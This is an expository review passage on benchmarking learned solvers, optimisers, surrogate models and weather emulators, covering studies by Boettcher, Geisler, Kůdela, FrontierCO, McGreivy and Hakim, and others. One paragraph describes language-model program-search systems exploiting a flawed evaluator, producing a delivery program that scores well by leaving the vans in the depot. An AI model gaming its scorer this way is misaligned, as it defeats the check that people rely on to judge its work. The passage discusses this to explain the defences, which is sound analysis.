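Boettcher (2022), in *Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms*, examined the same network on Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. On graphs of *n* nodes with three neighbours each, the network cut about 1.28*n* of the 1.5*n* edges, while a random division cuts half of them, or 0.75*n*.

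Schuetz and colleagues compared this with an estimated maximum of 1.41*n*, which gives the network a score of 91%. A random division scores 53% on the same scale. Measured as improvement over a random division, the network achieved 0.53*n* of a possible 0.66*n*, or 80%. Boettcher also measured improvement over a random division, but used a more accurate estimate of the maximum, and found that the network fell more than 15% short.

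He then tried the simplest search he could. It starts with a random division and moves a node to the other group whenever this cuts more edges, until no such move remains. Its results were barely worse than the network's. When he let the search make another 5*n* moves, including some that temporarily reduced the cut, the shortfall dropped to about 6%.

### The replies

Schuetz and colleagues answered both critics in 2023. In *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, they switched to GraphSAGE, a slightly different network design, and raised the penalty *P* from 2 to 10. This brought the ratio to about 0.947 for *d* = 3, level with the greedy algorithm, but they concede that a small gap may remain for *d* = 5. In *Reply to: Inability of a graph neural network heuristic*, GraphSAGE raised the cut from 1.28*n* to 1.337*n*, though they accept that Boettcher's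 longer search was still about 2% better.

They also rewrote the slow check, and the total time then grew as *n*^0.8, compared with *n*^1.15 for the greedy algorithm. This difference matters less than it seems to. If the greedy algorithm were still 100 times faster at a million nodes, the network would catch up only on graphs about 500,000 times larger. Growth slower than *n* cannot continue indefinitely either, because any method has to read every node.

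They mainly object that greedy methods do well on sparse graphs, where nodes have few neighbours, and that the critics chose unrepresentative cases. They cite their own later work on colouring graphs, in which a related network beat greedy methods on dense graphs. This is a reasonable point about the method's potential, but both the sparse graphs and the claim about existing solvers came from their own paper. They are much more modest in the reply to Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, where they write that they "do not claim to outperform all heuristics".

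They also point to a standard collection of Max-Cut problems on which the network came within about 1% of the best known results. On one of those problems, G49, the network cut 5,918 of the 6,000 edges, while all four rival methods in their table cut every edge. When every edge can be cut, a single pass through the graph that puts each node in the opposite group to its neighbour finds the perfect answer.

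### Denser graphs and newer networks

Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, varied both the size and the density of the graphs. They compared several newer methods, though not the network from the dispute, with the greedy algorithm and with ReduMIS, a version of the classical solver KaMIS. ReduMIS simplifies the graph, makes greedy choices, and then swaps nodes in and out of the set to improve it. It ran on one processor thread for at most 24 hours, while the newer methods had powerful graphics chips and up to 96 hours, including training. Each learned method trained on 4,000 graphs of the same kind as the test graphs, which made the test about as favourable to it as possible.

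The table gives the average size of the independent set over eight random graphs. iSCO is a sampling method that runs on graphics chips and uses no learning. The last three columns show learned methods.

| Nodes | Average neighbours | Greedy | ReduMIS | iSCO | LwD | LTFT | DIFUSCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 303.3 | 316.1 | 315.6 | 311.3 | 297.0 | 303.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60.6 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 63.9 | 60.9 | 55.4 |
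| 3,000 | 100 | 183.6 | 201.5 | 200.4 | 190.8 | 184.0 | 171.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 613.8 | 670.9 | No result | No result | No result | No result |

Schuetz and colleagues were right that density hurts the greedy algorithm. On graphs of 1,000 nodes, it found 96% as many nodes as ReduMIS when each node had ten neighbours on average, and 91% as many when each had 100. LwD, the oldest of the learned methods, beat the greedy algorithm by 2.6% and 5.4% respectively. But the learned methods also fell further behind ReduMIS as the graphs became denser. On small graphs, a few of the newer methods matched ReduMIS or found a fraction of a node more on average.

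To find out why LTFT did no better than the greedy algorithm, Wu and colleagues looked at the order in which it chose nodes. On most random graphs with at least 30 neighbours on average, it picked a node with the fewest remaining neighbours in more than 85% of steps, so it had largely learned the greedy rule. DIFUSCO, which proposes a whole set at once, rarely followed that rule. A round of local search raised its result on one group of 3,000-node graphs from 413 to 443, still below the greedy algorithm's 452.

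The test on real networks was less informative. The greedy algorithm tied for the best result on 100 graphs of online discussions, so the test could not distinguish good solvers from simple ones.

### Altering a problem while keeping the answer known

Researchers often train and test learned solvers on problems from the same generator, which may produce only easy ones. Harder problems are awkward to use as tests because somebody has to solve them first. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, avoided this by changing solved problems only in ways that let them know the new answer without solving the problem again.

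One of their problems was satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Take the formula

(*a* or *b* or not *c*) and (*a* or *c*).

Setting *a* to true satisfies both brackets, whatever the other values. Deleting *b* or adding alternatives to either bracket leaves the formula satisfiable, as long as *a* stays in both. Removing alternatives or adding whole brackets can't make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, because both changes only make it harder to satisfy.

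For the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, they add new cities. Suppose the shortest tour is 100 km, and a detour to the new city adds 3 km between two neighbouring stops on that tour, *P* and *Q*, and more between any other pair of cities. Removing the new city from any tour leaves a tour of the old cities, which is at least 100 km long. The detour adds at least 3 km, so no tour can be shorter than 103 km, and inserting the city between *P* and *Q* gives a tour of exactly that length.

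Geisler and colleagues tested NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable, on formulas with 10 to 40 variables. They used the network's gradients to find the changes most likely to mislead it, much as attackers do with image classifiers. Half the formulas were satisfiable, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test formulas | Regular training | With altered formulas in training |
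|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| Altered at random | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| Altered to mislead the network | 50.0% | 54.0% |

The network did worst on satisfiable formulas. Changing 0.2% of the terms brought its accuracy on them below 50%, and changing 5% brought it below 20%. Retraining on altered formulas helped a little, but adding 10% more ordinary training data did not. The retrained network was also better on most larger formulas, though not on one external collection.

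On the travelling-salesman problem, adding five well-placed cities to a 20-city map made one network's tours more than 2% longer than the shortest possible tour. A simple hand-written rule produces tours about 2.3% longer than the shortest on ordinary maps, so the network lost most of its advantage.

An engineer whose formulas vary more or less at random would expect a figure of about 86%. The 50% result shows that difficult formulas lie very close to the ones the network solves, and an engineer's own problems could be among the difficult ones if they come from a different source.

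### Optimisers that favour the centre

Nature-inspired optimisers keep a group of candidate solutions and move them by rules borrowed from evolution, bird flocks or wolf packs. Some, including particle swarms, have been in use for decades, and one catalogue now lists more than 250 nature-inspired methods. In *A critical problem in benchmarking and analysis of evolutionary computation methods* (2022), Jakub Kůdela of Brno University of Technology described a flaw in how researchers test new optimisers. Many popular test functions have their lowest point at zero, in the centre of the search space, which favours those optimisers with steps that pull candidates towards the centre.

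As an extreme example, suppose an "optimiser" halves *x* at every step and ignores the objective. Starting from 100, it reaches 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, after 20 steps. This looks like excellent convergence if the objective's lowest point is at 0, but if the lowest point is at 30, the final answer is wrong by about 30 and more steps will not help.

In a follow-up, *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (2023), Kůdela tested 90 published methods on 13 functions with 30 inputs each. He ran every method 20 times on each function, then shifted the function by 10% of the search range and ran the method 20 more times. The two versions should be about equally hard. He divided the average error on the shifted function by the average error on the original and took the geometric mean of these ratios over the 13 functions. He counted a mean above 10 as centre bias.

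Of the 90 methods he tested, 47 had it. The earliest of these dates from 2012, and most of the recent methods were affected. Particle swarm optimisation and differential evolution, both from the 1990s, had means of 0.97. The widely cited Grey Wolf Optimizer had a mean of about 890,000.

Moving the Rastrigin function reversed the ranking of two optimisers. On the original version, the Runge Kutta Optimizer, published in 2021, found the solution to within 0.00000001, while LSHADE, a well-regarded evolutionary method, had an average error of 10.8. On the moved version, the Runge Kutta Optimizer's error was 29.9 and LSHADE's was 11.0.

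The threshold of 10 is a judgement, and several methods fall close to it on either side. The largest ratios also depend on Kůdela's choice to treat every error below 0.00000001 as equal to that value. Neither point affects the clear cases. A method can also pass the test and still perform poorly. The Artificial Bee Colony method passed with a mean of 1.29, but its average error on the simplest function was above 4,000 in both positions.

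*A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) had already described this bias and listed test collections that avoid it by moving the optimum. An overview by Molina, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) still named inadequate benchmarking among the field's core problems.

### Large instances and programs written by language models

*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 learned solvers with the best classical ones on eight kinds of problem, including routing, scheduling and independent sets. The test cases come from competitions and public libraries, and the largest travelling-salesman problem has ten million cities. The cases are divided into easy sets, which classical solvers can now handle, and hard sets, which are open or very demanding. Each solver had one hour per case.

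The main measure is the gap between a solver's answer and the best known answer, where 0% matches the best known answer and 100% is a failure. LEHD, a network for routing problems, had a published gap of 0.72% on a standard test. In FrontierCO, its gap was 10% on the easy travelling-salesman cases and 77% on the hard ones. Because failures count as 100%, the 77% does not mean that its tours were 77% too long. A solver that failed on seven of ten cases and had a gap of 10% on the rest would average 73%. LEHD builds a tour one city at a time, so on the largest map it would have to run its network ten million times, and it returned nothing within the hour.

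Feng and colleagues attribute much of the decline to distribution shift, since the solvers had trained on artificial problems that differed from the test cases in size and structure. A separate experiment supports this explanation. One network quickly learned to predict the junctions of the shortest tree connecting a set of points on a plane, using straight-line distances, but a network trained on graphs without that geometry made no progress.

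The neural parts did help. On the easy travelling-salesman cases, adding the DIFUSCO network to a simple improvement rule reduced the gap from 20.1% to 4.2%. The classical solver LKH-3 had a gap of 0.03%. It remains unknown whether a network could improve a solver already that good.

Three of the 16 solvers use a language model to write a program, test it, and revise it according to its score. A program from Self-Refine beat KaMIS on the easy independent-set cases, and one from FunSearch beat the leading classical solver on the hard delivery-routing cases. The programs combined known techniques, such as simulated annealing and local search. But results varied widely between problems, and the approach fell far short on travelling-salesman cases.

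| Language-model solver | Average gap, easy cases | Average gap, hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 10.1% | 30.7% |
| Self-Refine | 8.2% | 22.0% |
| ReEvo | 7.3% | 19.3% |

Language models have improved considerably since 2025, so current models would probably do better than these averages suggest. The comparison also omits AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system that searches for programs in a similar way.

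All such systems depend on the evaluator that scores their programs. If the evaluator of a delivery problem scored only the distance driven, without checking that every customer received a delivery, the best-scoring program would leave the vans in the depot. The search would exploit an error in the evaluator, as the offline searches exploited errors in their surrogates. Feng and colleagues give invalid answers the worst possible score and hide the evaluation code from the language models. They also chose hard cases with no known optimal solutions, partly because a model cannot have memorised those solutions.

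### What an optimiser could report as confidence

A surrogate can give an uncertainty interval for each prediction. An optimiser's solution is usually easy to evaluate, so the uncertainty is about how much better another solution might be.

The strongest statement about a solution's quality is a proven bound. In the random graphs of the independent-set dispute, every node has *d* edges, and no edge joins two chosen nodes. A set of *k* chosen nodes therefore has *kd* different edges. A graph with *n* nodes has only *nd*/2 edges, so *k* cannot exceed *n*/2. When *d* was 3, the network chose 41.6% of the nodes, so its set was at least 83% of the maximum size. Schuetz and colleagues used tighter upper bounds, but those describe large random graphs in general, not each individual graph.

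Exact solvers such as Gurobi calculate a bound on the best possible answer during the search. If the best tour so far is 103 km and the solver has proved that none is shorter than 100 km, the tour is at most 3% too long. Comparing with the best known answer is a weaker check, because a solver that matches a best known tour of 103 km has a gap of zero even if the shortest tour is 100 km. FrontierCO reports gaps of this kind, and for some problems the best known answer comes from running a classical solver for up to two hours. Geisler and colleagues could measure true errors, as could Kůdela, because their test problems had known answers, but an engineer with a new problem has no known answer to compare with.

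Many optimisers make random choices, so their results also vary between runs. Reporting only the best run hides this variation. If a solver finds 400 nodes on average, with a standard deviation of 5, the best of 20 runs will average about 409. Schuetz and colleagues ran their network up to five times on a graph, repeating it only when the result was obviously poor, and kept the best result. Their error bars show the variation between 20 graphs, not between runs on one graph. Wu and colleagues kept the best of 20 runs for the greedy algorithm and all the learned methods, which makes that comparison fair, but an engineer who runs the solver once should expect a worse result. Geisler and colleagues trained each network with at least five seeds and reported the spread.

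An optimiser could also come with a record of its performance on a stated family of problems. If it comes within 5% of the optimum on all of 59 problems drawn at random from the family, an engineer can be 95% confident that it does so on at least 95% of the family. With 20 problems and no misses, that share falls to 86% at the same confidence, and with eight it falls to 69%. Wu and colleagues used eight graphs for each size and density. That is enough to compare averages, because large random graphs of one kind have independent sets of very similar size, but it would be weak evidence about rare failures. The original collectors of the FrontierCO cases often picked them for being difficult, so the cases are not a random sample. A solver's average gap there describes only those cases, so an engineer would need to test the solver again on a sample of the problems it is meant to solve.

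## What literature reviews and practitioner surveys show

When critics compared the independent-set network with a simple greedy algorithm, the greedy algorithm performed better. That is a single case, but McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, counted how often researchers compare new methods with weak baselines in one large field, the use of neural networks to solve the equations of fluid motion.

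Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change across space and time. Standard solvers take longer to reach higher accuracy. A learned solver is meant to give a good enough approximation in less time, so the standard solver is its natural baseline.

### How they found the papers

McGreivy and Hakim looked for every paper that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the method's speed with that of a standard solver. Papers that compared a proxy for speed, such as the number of grid cells, also counted. They started with researchers they knew, read the titles of everything those people had published since 2016, and added the co-authors of each paper that qualified. They then checked every paper that cites either of two key works. This gave them 258 authors and 358 candidate papers, of which 82 qualified. Keyword searches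 found no others. They stopped on 1 April 2023 and think any papers they missed probably have few citations.

The review excluded weather models, simulations that solve averaged equations, and surrogates that predict only a summary quantity. Its percentages therefore do not apply directly to surrogates like the Tsinghua aerofoil network, which predicts drag.

McGreivy and Hakim also left out physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which are trained to satisfy the equation itself instead of to reproduce example solutions. PINNs are among the most widely studied methods in the field, but both authors consider it settled that standard solvers are faster at ordinary simulation.

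### Two rules for a fair comparison

Their first rule is to compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers usually train a network on the output of a very accurate, slow solver, then report how much faster the network is than that solver. But the solver could also run faster if it were allowed to be less accurate. The speed-up that matters is

$$\frac{T_{\text{solver}}(\varepsilon)}{T_{\text{network}}},$$

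where *ε* is the network's error and *T*solver(*ε*) is the time the solver needs to reach the same error.

Suppose a two-dimensional simulation takes 100 seconds and has an error of 0.1%, while a network takes 0.1 seconds and has an error of 6.4%. The network is 1,000 times faster but less accurate. Making the solver's grid cells eight times as wide in both directions and its time steps eight times as long cuts its work by a factor of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, so it finishes in about 0.2 seconds. If its error grows with the square of the cell width, as it does for many common solvers, the error rises 64-fold to 6.4%. At equal accuracy, the network is only about twice as fast.

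Authors can also satisfy this rule by showing that the network is more accurate than a coarser run of the solver. A picture of two flows that look similar is not enough, because a coarse solver's output often looks similar too.

The other rule is to use an efficient solver. Applying it takes expertise, because which solvers are efficient depends on the equation. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 25 papers broke this rule. For six of these, they reproduced the main result and got much better performance from a different baseline. Three papers reported a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the results or appendix. One used a two-dimensional code for a one-dimensional problem.

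### Sixty papers out of 76

Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat a standard solver, four reported worse performance, and two reported similar or mixed results. Of those 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 made a fair comparison. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether a paper had followed a rule, they counted it as having done so.

At least 41 of the 76 papers in the table of verdicts broke the rule on equal accuracy, so more than half would fail even if the rule on efficient solvers were dropped. A sceptic might object to that second rule because the two authors decided which solvers count as efficient.

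The table also shows that only one of the 17 most-cited papers made a fair comparison. None of the 14 papers with fair comparisons reported a headline speed-up above five times, whereas headline claims in the other papers went as high as a million times. McGreivy and Hakim conclude that more impressive results were more likely to come from comparisons with weak baselines.

They then reproduced results from ten of the papers using stronger baselines. The table gives six of them. Advection is the transport of a substance by a flow, Burgers' equation is a simple model of waves that steepen into shocks, and flow solvers often use Poisson's equation to find the pressure.

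| Equation | Published claim for the network | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow, another network | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Advection, one dimension | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, one dimension | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, another network | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
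| Poisson's equation, two dimensions | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The stronger baseline beat the network in seven of the ten cases, and the network kept a smaller advantage in the other three. For the flow problem in the first row, McGreivy and Hakim replaced the published baseline, which used a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with a method that fits a polynomial inside each cell of a 7 by 7 grid. Dresdner and colleagues had already obtained, on a different type of chip, a result consistent with the second row.

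The ten papers McGreivy and Hakim chose were mainly highly cited work on one- and two-dimensional problems with regular shapes, where standard solvers are probably at their best. The share of reversals could be lower for flow around a complicated object. On the other hand, these speed comparisons ignore the time it takes to generate training data and train the network, which can be long, as it was for the Tsinghua aerofoil database.

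### Accuracy claims and error bars

McGreivy and Hakim checked claims about speed and accuracy but did not check calibration. A paper could satisfy both of their rules without reporting error bars.

Weak baselines matter for uncertainty because engineers can estimate a standard solver's grid error simply by running it on two grids. Suppose it predicts 210 drag counts on one grid and 204 on a grid with cells half as wide. If the error grows with the square of the cell width, the finer grid has a quarter of the coarser grid's error, so the 6-count difference is three quarters of the coarser grid's error. The coarser result is therefore about 8 counts too high and the finer one about 2. This works only when the grids are fine enough for the error to follow that pattern, and it does not measure errors in the equations. An engineer who picks a neural network over an equally fast coarse solver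 gives up this check and has to get error bars some other way.

### The results that did not appear

If authors seldom publish failures, a reader who surveys the literature will overestimate how well a method works, even if every published comparison is fair. McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs of this. In a random sample of papers on machine learning for such equations, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones.

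They also found selective reporting within papers. Some authors gave running times for only some equations, or highlighted only the equation on which their method did best. Others measured performance in unusual ways that made a poor result look better.

They assume that researchers who use PINNs know that PINNs are slower than standard solvers, and so have a negative result to report. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard solvers, 61 (80%) mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract. Five (8%) of 60 randomly chosen PINN papers on fluid equations did so.

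This gap overstates the bias. Papers had to compare speed with a standard solver to be included in the group of 76, but the PINN papers did not. Only seven of the 60 PINN papers made such a comparison anywhere, and five of those seven (71%) put it in the abstract. The two groups therefore look similar among papers that discuss speed, although seven is a very small number. The remaining evidence of bias is that the other 53 PINN papers left out a comparison that would probably have been unflattering, though some of their authors may have been interested in something other than speed.

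The count of 76 wins to four losses does not have this flaw, because the search would have picked up papers that reported a loss. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias but no proof. Researchers may abandon a slow method before they have anything to publish, which would also mislead readers of the literature.

### Why the comparisons go wrong

McGreivy and Hakim, who do not accuse anyone of fraud, note that machine-learning researchers often lack expertise in numerical methods and that numerical analysts have published few benchmarks to help them choose a baseline. Even specialists find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest on a given equation. Researchers also make many choices about which equations to test, which settings to use and which results to emphasise. Journals, conferences and employers reward positive results. If researchers make some of these choices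 after seeing the results, a small preference for positive ones each time can add up to a large bias.

They want authors to plot the amount of computation against accuracy, compare their method with both standard solvers and other learned solvers, and explain in a separate passage why the baseline is strong. They think reviewers should reject a paper for making an unfair comparison, but not because its method performs worse than the baseline.

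McGreivy and Hakim also recommend registered reports, in which reviewers judge a study's plan before anyone runs the experiments, and the journal commits to publishing the outcome. They also propose that funders pay domain scientists to set challenge problems that standard methods can't solve, or can solve only with great effort. Such problems would have a clear test of success and leave little room for weak baselines. They admit that all of this would mean more work and more negative results for researchers.

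### Data leakage

Comparing a new method with a weak baseline exaggerates its advantage over rivals. So does data leakage, which inflates the new method's results because information about the test cases has slipped into the training data.

Leakage is easy to cause by accident. Suppose a database contains 12 simulations of each aerofoil, at different speeds, and an engineer puts a random 20% of all the simulations into the test set. For any test simulation, the chance that the other 11 simulations of its shape are also in the test set is 0.2¹¹, or about one in 50 million, so the surrogate has almost certainly trained on every shape in the test. If its typical error is 1 drag count on shapes it trained on and 6 on new ones, the measured error will be 1. Holding back whole shapes would give 6, which is the relevant error for a designer who wants to try new shapes. Leakage can also make error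 bars too narrow, as it did when Lawal and colleagues split the turbofan data by row instead of by engine.

Kapoor and Narayanan, whose work McGreivy and Hakim cite, gathered 22 articles from 17 fields that had examined reproducibility problems in 294 papers. They argue that science based on machine learning has a reproducibility crisis and that leakage is a common cause. The range of fields suggests that the problem isn't confined to one discipline. The 294 papers can't be used to estimate a rate, though, because they come from separate investigations and are not a random sample of surrogate studies.

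### An audit of 17 surrogate papers

Semenova, Sheinkman and colleagues (2025) looked at surrogate studies in particular. In *SMRS*, a position paper presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, they argue that surrogate modelling needs a common reporting standard.

The June 2025 version audits 17 papers from fields including climate science, geophysics, materials and engineering. It reports that most describe the surrogate's architecture and accuracy, but that few consistently state how the authors collected and sampled the data, whether they quantified uncertainty, or how they dealt with limitations.

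That version gives no count more precise than "few" for uncertainty. It contains item-by-item assessments of only three papers, which the team selected because they had the most detail. Readers therefore cannot work out how many of the 17 papers reported an error bar or how many tested one. The finding also covers only what the papers reported, so the other authors may have tried to estimate uncertainty without reporting it.

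The selection is loose in places. One of the 17 papers is itself a review of groundwater surrogates. Another, judging by its title, is about a surrogate fuel, which in combustion research usually means a simple chemical mixture that stands in for a real fuel. Two papers date from 2015, although Semenova and colleagues describe all 17 as recent.

One of the three detailed assessments covers a network that predicts storm surges on the Louisiana coast. Its developers trained it on simulations of 645 artificial storms on the 2020 landscape and 90 of those storms on each of ten possible future landscapes. They tested it by leaving one future landscape out of the training data at a time, which is close to how a planner would use it. They also checked whether it gave the right annual probabilities of flooding.

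The network gives one prediction for each place and storm, with no error bar. Semenova and colleagues still tick both uncertainty items, because a tick means that the authors supplied enough information about an item, not that they did it well. A reader of such a form can see at once that a surrogate has no error bars, but someone who only counted ticks would conclude that its uncertainty reporting was complete.

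Another assessment covers a model of sea surface temperature. Its developers trained it on observations from 1981 to 2000 and tested it on those from 2001 to 2018. They used an ensemble of slightly different starting states to track how uncertainty develops over time. Semenova and colleagues define a surrogate as a stand-in for a known process that takes substantial resources to run, and contrast it with a model fitted to observations without reference to such a process. The sea surface temperature model does not fit their definition neatly because it was trained on recorded temperatures.

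Neither paper directly compares its method's running time with that of the slow method it is meant to replace, although both are among the best-documented papers in the audit. Readers therefore cannot check for the kind of unfair comparison that worried McGreivy and Hakim.

### What the proposed standard asks for

The standard is a five-part checklist covering why the authors need a surrogate, where the data came from, what kind of model they chose, how they trained it, and how they evaluated it. The first part is useful because, as Semenova and colleagues point out, a simulation may be slow because of inefficient code, and faster code might make a surrogate unnecessary.

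Authors should state whether they estimate uncertainty, by what method, and how they use the result. If they use the surrogate's predictions in a further calculation, they should carry the uncertainty through or at least test how sensitive the outcome is to it.

For surrogates that give probabilities, the standard recommends simulation-based calibration or an equivalent check. The user draws parameter values from the model's starting assumptions, generates artificial data from them, and fits the model to that data. Suppose the user does this 1,000 times, each time drawing 99 plausible parameter values from the fit and counting how many are below the value used to generate the data. If the stated uncertainty is right, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so each should occur about ten times. If the uncertainty is too narrow, counts near 0 and 99 occur too often.

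Testing with artificial data is a good way to find mistakes in the fitting procedure, but it is a weaker test of a surrogate because the data come from the model's own assumptions. A Gaussian process whose kernel does not suit the simulator can pass and still have poor error bars. To find that problem, the engineer has to measure coverage on new runs of the real simulator. Semenova and colleagues mention coverage as one way to judge how well a surrogate serves its purpose, but authors could fill in the calibration item without it.

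The checklist has a similar gap on speed. It includes an item on computational gains and losses, but authors could address it by comparing the surrogate with a solver that is inefficient or more accurate than necessary. Adding the two fairness rules would take only a couple of lines.

### One standard or many?

Semenova and colleagues argue that a common form would not slow innovation, as some researchers may fear, because people would have to document their choices but would still be free to make them. They suggest introducing the standard gradually to answer another possible objection, that old or proprietary software makes the extra documentation hard to produce. They also note that institutions and suitable tools have helped similar data-sharing principles to spread.

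The remaining objection, that each field has its own needs, is harder to answer. *AI-Powered Surrogate Modelling for Multiscale Combustion* (2026), a review of surrogates for burning fuels, shows how specific those needs can be. It asks researchers to report the size of the chemical model, the solver's tolerances and the hardware, and to time training, prediction and the complete workflow separately. It also asks for errors in quantities that affect decisions, such as the delay before ignition or the amount of nitrogen oxides, as well as average errors at individual points.

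Another item on its list is whether a surrogate conserves physical quantities over a long run. If a network adds 0.01% to the total mass at every time step, the error in one step is too small to notice, but after 10,000 steps the mass has grown by a factor of about 2.7 (1.0001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). A general form with a field for "predictive performance" would not prompt anyone to check for this drift.

In building science, Hou and Evins (2024) propose their own protocol in *A protocol for developing and evaluating neural network-based surrogate models* and apply it to predicting energy use in buildings. They say that most studies do not adequately describe how the researchers developed their surrogates, much as Semenova and colleagues found in other fields.

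The two approaches can be combined. A common form could cover what every surrogate has, such as a training set, a way of splitting the data and a measured coverage. Each field could then add its own quantities and name the solvers it accepts as efficient baselines. Semenova and colleagues allow for this by letting fields keep their own formats and tests.

A checklist works only if people use it and someone checks the answers. The combustion review, published in April 2026, about three years after McGreivy and Hakim ended their search, still recommends that authors start defining their baselines and give calibrated intervals more routinely. This suggests that neither practice is yet routine, at least in combustion research.

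### Asking engineers instead of reading papers

Published papers may not reflect practice inside companies, where engineers have no need to impress reviewers but may have less time for testing. Surveys could show what these engineers do, but the engineering-simulation association NAFEMS, the consultancy McKinsey and the simulation-software company SimScale have mostly asked practitioners whether they use AI and what they expect from it. SimScale also sells AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in high expectations.

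A firm that has adopted surrogates may check their error bars on every project or never. To find out, a survey would need a question such as "Before you last relied on a surrogate, on how many new simulations did you test its error bars, and how many results fell inside them?" It would also be useful to know how many engineers couldn't answer.

Surveys also overstate adoption when users are more likely to reply than non-users. Suppose 20% of engineers use surrogates, and 15% of users but only 5% of non-users reply to a survey on AI. Out of 1,000 engineers, 30 users and 40 non-users would reply, so estimated adoption would be 43%, more than double the true figure. A larger survey with the same response rates would have the same bias.

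### How much weight the counts can bear

The surrogate audit's main limitation is its small sample of 17 papers. If the full assessments had shown that 12 of them gave no error bars, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 44% to 90%, even if the papers were a random sample. The papers also come from about ten fields, fewer than two per field on average, so any comparison between fields would be guesswork.

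The fluid-equation review provides stronger evidence. McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every eligible paper, so random sampling error is a minor concern. The larger concerns are which papers they missed and whether another expert would have graded the rest the same way.

Agreement between graders can be measured. Suppose two experts each fail 60 of the 76 papers and give the same verdict on 68 of them, or 89%. Two people who failed papers at random at that rate would already agree on about 67%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

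$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.895-0.668}{1-0.668}\approx 0.68$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, both experts would fail 56 papers and at least one would fail 64, so the share with weak baselines would be between 74% and 84%. That much disagreement would not change the conclusion that most papers had weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim also publish their reasons for each verdict, so other specialists can dispute individual verdicts.

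None of these counts gives the share of surrogate studies that measure coverage, which is the number that matters most for error bars. A team could estimate it without much difficulty by drawing 100 surrogate papers at random from one year and recording whether each gives error bars, reports their coverage on held-back cases, and tests them outside the training conditions. If 20 of the 100 reported coverage, the share among all surrogate papers from that year would probably be between 13% and 29%. The count would still miss any teams that tested their error bars but left the result out.

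## Weather emulators, where forecasts are checked every day

Nobody has counted how often engineers test a surrogate's error bars, but weather forecasters test theirs constantly because they can compare their forecast probabilities with the actual weather within days. Neural networks now produce some of these probabilities.

These networks are surrogates, which meteorologists usually call emulators. They learn mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining old observations with a physical model. ECMWF also runs the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physical simulation whose forecasts the emulators have to beat.

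### How to make 50 different forecasts

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same period. If 15 of its 50 members predict rain in Paris on Friday, the forecast chance of rain is 30%. To make the members of its physical ensemble differ, ECMWF starts each one from a slightly different estimate of the current weather and adds random changes to the model as it runs (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS-CRPS*). Some of the changes to the starting state are "singular vectors", disturbances chosen because they grow quickly.

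Changing the starting state to produce an ensemble worked poorly for the first learned models. Developers had trained them to minimise mean squared error, so each forecast approximated the average of the possible outcomes and became blurrier further ahead. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) tried this method on one such model, GraphCast. The resulting ensemble was consistently overconfident and beat ECMWF's on only 27% of the targets they scored.

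Google DeepMind's GenCast uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It starts from random noise and, guided by the two most recent states of the atmosphere, refines it in 20 steps into a plausible state 12 hours later. Repeating this 30 times gives a 15-day forecast, and starting again from different noise gives another member of the ensemble. Each 12-hour forecast takes 39 evaluations of the network, so each member takes 1,170.

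ECMWF's learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, puts random noise inside the network instead. It needs one network evaluation for every six hours of forecast, or 60 per member. To make the noise produce useful differences between members, ECMWF trains the network by running two members from the same starting state, comparing both with what happened, and adjusting the network to improve a score for the pair. The network thus learns how much its forecasts should differ, whereas the designers of a physical ensemble choose the size of the random changes themselves.

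Neither system is free of the physical model. Both take their starting states, and the small variations in them, from ECMWF's physical system.

### Scoring an ensemble

The usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For *M* members with values *x*ⱼ and an observed value *y*,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|x_j-x_k|$$

The first term is the average error of the members, and the second lowers the score the more they disagree. Lower scores are better. For a single forecast, the score is the absolute error.

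Suppose the temperature is 23 degrees. Three members at 20, 22 and 24 have an average error of 1.67 and a credit of 0.89, for a score of 0.78. If all three members had said 22, the score would be 1.00. With members at 12, 22 and 32, it would be 2.56. The average forecast is 22 in all three cases, but the score penalises a spread that is too narrow or too wide. Over many forecasts, an ensemble whose probabilities are correct gets the best possible average score.

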